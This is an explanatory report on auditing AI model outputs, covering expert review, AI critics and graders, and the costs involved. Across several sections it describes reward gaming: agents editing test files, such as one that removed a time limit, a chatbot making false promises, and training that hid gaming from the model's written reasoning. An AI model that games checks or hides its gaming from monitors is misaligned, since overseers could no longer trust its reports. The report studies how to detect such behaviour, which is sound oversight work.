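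Questions that experts wrote specifically for benchmarks also had faults. In a benchmark on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, the reviewers corrected 29 of 50 questions and dropped one. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the reviewers kept only 116 of the 202 questions. For this benchmark, too, they examined only apparent failures, so they had little chance of finding wrong answers that had been marked correct.

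An expert's flags can become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose a specialist makes a mistake in 4 of 50 reference solutions. If the model gets 20 problems wrong, most of the flags will be correct. But if it gets only one wrong, about four flags in five will be the specialist's own errors, and an audit that reports all five as the model's failures will overstate its error rate fivefold. Before reporting a rejected answer as wrong, the auditors should have another specialist solve the problem without seeing the model's answer or the first specialist's.

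## Experts working with AI critics, tools and the model's working record

Reviewers who see only a finished output miss many errors. The teachers in the study by Dong and colleagues caught 44% of the planted errors, and the doctors checking drafted replies caught about a third. Auditors can try to help reviewers catch more by giving them an AI critic (a language model that lists possible faults) or more to examine than the output itself.

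### CriticGPT

OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, from GPT-4. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that a critic missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues blame the short reviews first, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

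A second test used natural bugs that earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People had already caught all of these bugs, so the test can't show whether a critic finds natural errors that people miss.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, AI critics that made more comments caught more bugs, but also reported more faults that were trivial or didn't exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the unassisted ones. A second contractor preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

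The result closest to an audit concerns ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a person reviewed it again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Reading a critique may also lead a reviewer to mark down a good answer. Even so, running a critic over outputs that experts have passed looks like a good way to choose which ones to reread.

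### A hundred errors in psychology papers

Critics have improved since then, but they still fail to catch omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting key passages. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so Litvak made them subtler. Several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial review tools.

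The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Adding a different model revealed more errors, but running the same model three times did not, so an auditor with a limited budget should add a different critic before rerunning the same one.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (a study plan filed in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak didn't test human reviewers, so experts might have missed these omissions too, but a checklist of what every paper must report would remind them to check.

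Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone who has to check the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. If it caught each error with a single comment, the other 441 were about something else. Some of those were probably right, because the original papers had faults of their own, but an expert would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find out. Litvak used an AI grader to match comments to planted errors and checked only a few of its results.

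### Showing reviewers the evidence instead of the verdict

A critic can also do harm if reviewers defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and judges whether sentences from Gemini's answers are accurate. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker.

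Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on those 280 sentences. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct and 61.5% when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence raised the first figure to 79.3% and did not lower the second, which was 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86%, but made people significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The people who saw everything therefore did no better overall than those with no help.

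*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar deference. On 122 items where a model had low confidence, people who saw its suggestions adopted the wrong ones 61% of the time. In that study, though, accuracy on those items was no lower than without help, perhaps because the people who followed bad advice would often have been wrong anyway.

The raters in Jain and colleagues' study were online workers, and practice changed the result. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quoted evidence no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Specialists may resemble this later group more than the first. A cautious auditor would have experts record a verdict before they see any AI comments, then show them the comments with quoted evidence and have them record a second. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would show how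 much the critic changed the experts' judgments, and an expert could check whether the changes were improvements.

### AI graders calibrated on expert labels

Auditors can also use expert verdicts to tune an AI grader, which then reads far more outputs than the experts could. Ren and colleagues did this with expert labels on 300 science solutions, using 180 to adjust the grading instructions and keeping 120 for a final test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 then voted on whether each solution was a shortcut. No model judged its own work, and a solution needed two votes to be flagged.

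The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, but a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65%. The panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 good solutions (17%). It caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Detection would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the sample contained extra solutions that an earlier AI grader had flagged.

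If an auditor used such a panel on outputs of which 5% were gamed, the panel would flag about 19% of all outputs, and about five out of six flags would be wrong. Experts would have to check every flagged output, and the panel would still miss two-fifths of the gamed ones.

Better instructions fixed only some of the mistakes. They helped the graders stop accepting text merely because it looked like a derivation. But a grader often has to redo the work to see that a step is missing, for example by calculating the metal content of rival compounds, and instructions don't help a grader that can't do the chemistry. Stricter wording can also make a grader flag too many solutions. Under the strictest rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of solutions, so Ren and colleagues gave it an earlier version of the rules.

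Looking for errors is also different from looking for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tried a grader that checked each step of a solution for mistakes without considering what the problem was meant to test. It found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the solutions that took shortcuts and faulted 53.0% of the properly derived ones, usually for small slips. Whoever runs an audit for reward gaming has to tell the AI graders, as well as the experts, what kind of work the output was supposed to contain.

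Newer models seem to make better graders. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that OpenAI uses on ChatGPT conversations. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts than o3's, and o3's were closer than o1's. The newer judges also found more of the real problems without a matching rise in false alarms.

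OpenAI's judges start from conversations where the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy people, but it is much less suited to finding reward gaming that succeeds in pleasing the user, because someone who is happy with a flattering or falsely confident answer shows no sign that anything is wrong.

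AI graders have done best on short programs. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. It compared AI graders, hidden tests and software that detects changes to the test files, and included a manual review of the flagged cases. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a grader raised one false alarm and missed no known gaming.

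The hidden tests were less reliable. Of 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were gamed, three used a rough method that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more programs with rough methods passed every test, including the hidden ones.

However, the graders' near-perfect record is based on very few cases. The paper's rates imply only four gamed programs among the clear problems, and GPT-5 missed two cases on the nine ambiguous problems. Gabor and colleagues also did only spot checks on the programs that no method had flagged, so they could easily have missed gaming that fooled every method. They note that other researchers found AI graders much less accurate on larger software projects.

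### Looking beyond the output

The graders in these studies mostly read the same text that a human reviewer would. Some kinds of gaming can't be detected from that text, and each additional source of evidence exposes different kinds.

| Additional evidence | Gaming it can expose | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code on new inputs | Stored answers and programs fitted to known tests | Rough methods that happen to work on the new inputs too |
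| Looking up each source | Invented references and claims that the source doesn't support | Accurate quotations chosen to mislead |
| The record of the model's actions | Copied solutions, altered tests and pretended searches | Guesses presented as derivations |
| The model's written reasoning | Shortcuts that the model mentions | Shortcuts that it doesn't mention |

Running the code helps AI reviewers as well as people. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT and compares a reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could search the whole project and run the program. Human evaluators found that the second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Catching more problems usually means raising more false alarms, but the second reviewer avoided this trade-off because running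 a program can settle whether a suspected fault is real.

The reviewer was better at finding known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the bugs in the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty. It may also be that a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, so auditors should be wary of relying on a reviewer from the same family as the model they are auditing. In practice the difference was modest. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on Codex's work and 53% of comments on human work.

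Looking up sources takes little expertise, so software or an assistant can do most of it and give the expert the relevant passage. The expert should also see the text around each quotation, because a search for the exact words would not reveal selective quotation like that in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The record of a model's actions can reveal gaming even when the result is correct. In one of the runs that Gabor and colleagues reviewed, Google's Gemini agent edited the testing script to remove its time limit. Its final program was correct and passed the original tests, so a reviewer who saw only the program would have found nothing wrong. But on a harder problem, the same edit could hide a program that is too slow to use.

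For a chatbot, the record includes what happened later in the conversation. Sheahan describes an assistant that promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. Someone who graded only the first reply would have seen a polite promise. In another case, the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain columns. The mistake became clear when the user reported losing all the data. Auditors can catch more of these failures if they sample whole conversations and wait until the user has had time to respond.

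Written reasoning is often the most revealing part of the record, since it may include a statement that the model is going to guess, but it is also the easiest part for training to spoil. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Signs of reward gaming in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with gaming became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of gaming that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

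If the 26% fairly measures how much gaming increased, the amount of gaming that the model openly mentioned fell by about 10%, so an auditor who counted admissions would have reported a small improvement. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, such admissions stayed roughly constant. Auditors therefore need to know whether the developer trained on the model's reasoning before they rely on its admissions.

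### Using the experts' grades in training

A developer that has paid experts to find faults will want to train the model on their findings. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to do this when the expert can read only a small share of the outputs. A cheaper AI grader scores every attempt during training. At intervals, the expert comments on a fresh sample, and the researchers use those comments to update the grader.

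Ye and Benton used a stronger AI model as the "expert" in these experiments so that they could compare the method with having the expert grade everything. One small model wrote short stories and another wrote plans for research on AI alignment. Training directly on the expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 grades. When they instead fine-tuned the cheap grader on the expert's comments, the research planner reached the same expert score with a tenth as many grades. The story writer needed a third as many to reach the same score, and a twentieth as many to get about 80% of the improvement.

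The expert's written comments mattered, because a grader trained only on numerical scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after each update. The expert's opinion of the stories fell while the grader's scores rose. Choosing the cases where the grader and the expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random, at least when the comments went into the grader's instructions. The random sample and written reasons from a good audit are therefore also good training material.

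Even good graders agreed less with the expert as training continued, because the model was learning what earned points from the grader. Ye and Benton could measure this only because they kept consulting the expert. But the same expert also gave the final scores. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness in the expert's judgment, those scores would have gone up too.

One such weakness is that outputs can become too similar. When the researchers trained directly on the expert's grades for too long, the outputs lost their variety, and the researchers had to stop the training by hand. An expert who reads only one story at a time cannot notice this.

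Ren and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem without any training. They used the same expert labels to build their AI panel and to write the instructions that told models not to take shortcuts. Under the strictest instructions, the shortcut rate measured by the panel fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. The models may really have taken fewer shortcuts, and they did decline many more problems. They may also have learned from the instructions how to present solutions so that the panel would pass them. No expert graded the new solutions, so the size of each effect is unknown.

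Refusing to train on audit grades would avoid this, but it would leave known faults in the model. Once a developer trains on the grades, the experts' approval becomes part of the proxy, and their detection rate is likely to fall for the same reasons as any other rater's. Suppose the hospital's doctors complain that discharge summaries don't say when to seek emergency care. After training, every summary might contain a stock sentence about going to hospital if symptoms get worse. Every summary would then meet the original criterion, but a doctor who checked whether it named the warning signs for the patient's condition might find little improvement.

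Auditing fresh outputs isn't enough, because the model has learned what the old graders look for. Trębacz and colleagues keep OpenAI's training grader separate from the reviewer it gives to programmers, partly because a model that learns to score well with one grader may become harder to review. An audit can do the same by splitting its experts and criteria into two groups at the start and giving the developer grades and comments from only one.

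If both groups flag 10% of summaries before training, and after it the first group flags 4% and the second flags 9%, most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the first group's criteria. The auditors would need a control sample to rule out a change in either group's strictness. AI graders tuned on the first group's labels count as part of that group.

The second group loses its independence over time. A developer that tries ten versions of a model and releases the one this group likes best has selected for the group's approval, even if its grades were never used in training. The auditors can slow this loss by reporting results only for versions the developer has already decided to release, and by replacing some of the experts and criteria each time.

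## What expert audits cost

Most of the cost of an expert audit is the experts' time. Several studies report how long reviews took, and news stories and job advertisements show what experts can earn, but nobody seems to have published the full cost of auditing a deployed model.

### How long a review takes

The best figure for ordinary professional work comes from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task they had not graded before, and the tasks took people an average of 404 minutes to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a review costs $86, based on median wages of about $47 an hour. They say this probably understates the market cost, because they recruited highly experienced people. At $100 an hour, the same review would cost about $182.

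Review time varies with the kind of work. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI's CriticGPT study typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, and reviewers for the *BMJ* took nearly two hours per paper. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents tried to reproduce published AI research from scratch, and grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours. The paper's cost comparison assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, which looks low for work that can take tens of hours.

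METR asked its maintainers to record how long they spent on each patch, but its report doesn't give the times. There also seems to be no good published average for how long doctors take to grade AI-written answers or patients' records, so the half hour in the example below is an assumption.

### What experts earn

Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake recruit many of the experts who grade AI work for developers. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Surge AI has offered as much as $1,000 an hour for startup chief executives and venture capital partners (Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, also based on Bloomberg).

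AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rate that each recruiting platform advertised in early December 2026. These medians vary widely.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Rates differ partly because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Experts hired at a low rate may also lack the specialization an audit needs, such as a nurse hired for an audit that requires a cardiologist.

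Contractors don't necessarily receive the advertised rates. Mercor claimed on its website in January that it paid an average of $86 an hour, as Angelo reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026). By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. If the average rate hadn't changed, contractors were working an average of about 11 hours a week.

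The developer also pays the recruiting firm's share. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research company, estimates Mercor's gross revenue at a yearly rate of $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. Contractors' pay in August ran at roughly $1.5 billion a year. The dates don't match and the revenue is an outsider's estimate, but clients may be paying about $1.40 to $1.70 for every dollar that reaches an expert. None of these reports gives a separate rate for auditing live outputs.

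### The cost of finding one case

The cost of grading one output is

cost per output = hours × hourly rate × number of graders + adjudication.

Suppose the hospital has two doctors each spend half an hour reading every discharge summary, at $100 an hour per doctor. The reading costs 0.5 × $100 × 2 = $100 per summary. If the doctors disagree about one summary in ten and a third doctor spends half an hour on each of those, adjudication adds an average of $5 per summary, which the calculations below leave out.

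Most of that money goes on reading good work. The cost of finding a gamed output is

cost per gamed output found = cost per output ÷ (share gamed × detection rate).

If 1% of outputs are gamed and reviewers catch half of those, they find an average of one case per 200 outputs, which costs $20,000 at $100 per review. In a targeted sample where 20% of outputs are gamed, the cost per case found falls to $1,000. But auditors won't see gamed outputs that the targeting missed, and they can't use the rate of gaming in the sample as the rate for all outputs.

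Finding each case of gaming costs more when gaming is rarer or harder to spot. If training on approval lowers the detection rate from 50% to 25%, the cost per detected case in the random sample doubles to $40,000. It also doubles if the developer fixes half of the gaming, but in that case the increase reflects an improvement.

The bad outputs that cost the most to find can be the most useful. In the hospital's earlier combined sample, at $100 a review, the 60 bad summaries among the 200 suspect ones would cost $333 each to find, and the four among the 200 others would cost $5,000 each. But those four accounted for more than half of the estimated total of bad summaries. A hospital that judged the audit by its cost per bad summary would drop the reviews of the second group, even though they revealed most of the problem.

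Having a second doctor grade the same summaries is also an expensive way to find more cases. Say one doctor catches 40% of gamed outputs and a pair catches 50%, because the two tend to miss the same ones. Each case the first doctor finds costs $12,500, and each additional case the second finds costs $50,000. If the hospital only wants examples of gaming, it should have the second doctor read different summaries. It needs two doctors on the same summaries to measure how much they agree.

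Estimating a rate costs even more. To measure a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need about 1,500 summaries, or $150,000, even if its doctors never made a mistake. Halving that margin would quadruple the cost. For very rare behaviour, finding even one case is expensive. To be fairly sure of seeing one case of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, a single reader would have to read roughly 8,500 replies, which would cost about $71,000 at five minutes a reply.

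In GDPval, a large grading exercise, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took an hour and experts were paid $100 an hour, grading one model would cost about $200,000. Experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work together, which would have saved time. Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense as one of the benchmark's limitations.

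An average cost per case also doesn't account for how serious each failure is. When experts re-examined GPT-5 work that had been rated worse than a person's, they classed about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Finding a catastrophic failure by random sampling would cost about 33 times as much as finding an ordinary one, if reviewers were equally likely to notice either kind.

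### When the task takes a day or a week

Models now often finish tasks that would take a specialist a day or more, and the output takes longer to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates from the GDPval figures that a review takes 27% of the time an expert needs to do the task. The table applies that share to longer tasks, assuming two graders at $100 an hour, 1% of outputs gamed and half of those caught.

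| Time a specialist needs for the task | One review | Cost per output | Cost per gamed output found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 32 minutes | about $110 | about $22,000 |
| 8 hours | 2.2 hours | about $430 | about $86,000 |
| 40 hours | 10.8 hours | about $2,200 | about $430,000 |

The 27% is an average over tasks of very different lengths, and it may not hold for the longest ones. A week's work might produce a short memo or thousands of lines of code, and the memo is much quicker to read. Starace and colleagues' assumption of 12 hours is close to the 27%, since their human participants spent 48 hours on the same kind of task. Their "tens of hours" would be a larger share. If the quick reviews in GDPval missed problems, as quick reviews usually do, thorough reviews would take longer.

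If each review costs 27% as much as doing the task from scratch, four graders cost more than paying one expert to do it. Reviewing every output also limits what an organisation gains from using the model. *Counting the Bandages* points out that even if the model worked instantly and never needed correcting, an expert who reviewed everything could be at most about 3.7 times as fast as one working alone. Reviewing a random tenth of the outputs would raise that limit to about 37 times, so organisations have a strong incentive to check only a sample, but then nobody catches the errors in the other nine-tenths.

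Auditors can reduce the cost by grading only part of each output. Starace and colleagues divided the requirements for each paper into criteria that an expert who knew the paper could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 papers had 8,316 criteria in total, an average of 416 per paper. Checking 416 criteria at 15 minutes each would take 104 hours, but checking a random 40 of them would take at most 10.

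This saves less time than it seems to. The expert still has to learn the paper first, and each set of criteria took many tens of hours to write. A benchmark can reuse those criteria for hundreds of attempts at the same task, but users of a deployed model nearly all ask for something different. Checking parts separately can also miss a failure of the whole. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, a database's features worked one at a time but not together.

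### Finding experts who are free to do it

Qualified reviewers aren't always available, even for pay. For *PaperBench*, OpenAI asked the researchers behind 42 papers for help, and 20 agreed. METR recruited maintainers by cold email and had only one each for two of its three projects.

Auditors also compete with developers to hire the same experts. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's yearly revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Many of these experts have other jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a hospital paediatrician who trains AI for 10 hours a week. At that pace, ten doctors would need 15 weeks to grade the hospital's 1,500 summaries twice, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

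Confidentiality further reduces the number of experts who can do audits. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating replies to real ChatGPT prompts to improve its models. They don't see usernames, and software filters out personal details first, though OpenAI acknowledges that it misses some. The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the user lives. Someone grading medical or legal answers needs more of this context than most reviewers, which makes the user easier to identify. A hospital might therefore let only its own staff read the records, and they may be the people who chose the software or use it every day.

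Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when the main employers of expert graders are the companies under audit. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour from a developer has a reason not to upset it. Contractors also write scoring guides that developers use in training. If a lawyer who wrote these guides later audits the model, even an honest one may miss more of its gaming than an equally skilled outsider would.

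Auditors can ask applicants which developers' models they have worked on, but the applicants may not be allowed to answer. Contractors work in secret under "hefty non-disclosure agreements", according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An auditor could require applicants to declare, yes or no, whether they have worked on the audited developer's models and exclude anyone who can't, but would then lose some of the most experienced graders.

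### The price of AI grading

AI grading costs far less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used several AI graders to check student answers, essays, chatbot replies and medical responses against written criteria. A thousand checks, each of one response against one criterion, cost between about one cent and $4.11, depending on the grader. At the top price, checking all 20,000 of the hospital's summaries against ten criteria each would cost about $820, compared with $2 million for having two doctors read them all. The AI grading would probably cost somewhat more than $820, because the grader would also have to read each patient's file.

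The difference is smaller for long and complicated work. In *PaperBench*, an AI grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt at March 2025 prices, compared with an assumed $1,200 for an expert. It processed about 50 million tokens each time. The same grader built on the stronger o1 cost about $830 and was only slightly more accurate. Grading just the code, without checking whether it ran or gave the right results, cost about $10 but left out the evidence most likely to expose a fake.

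These prices also exclude what experts would charge to measure how often the grader is wrong. At $100 each, the 200 or so labelled examples in Lee and colleagues' calculation would cost the hospital $20,000, about 24 times as much as running the grader on every summary. The grader's error rates may change with each new version of the model, so if the supplier updated the model every month, labelling new examples for each version would cost the hospital $240,000 a year.
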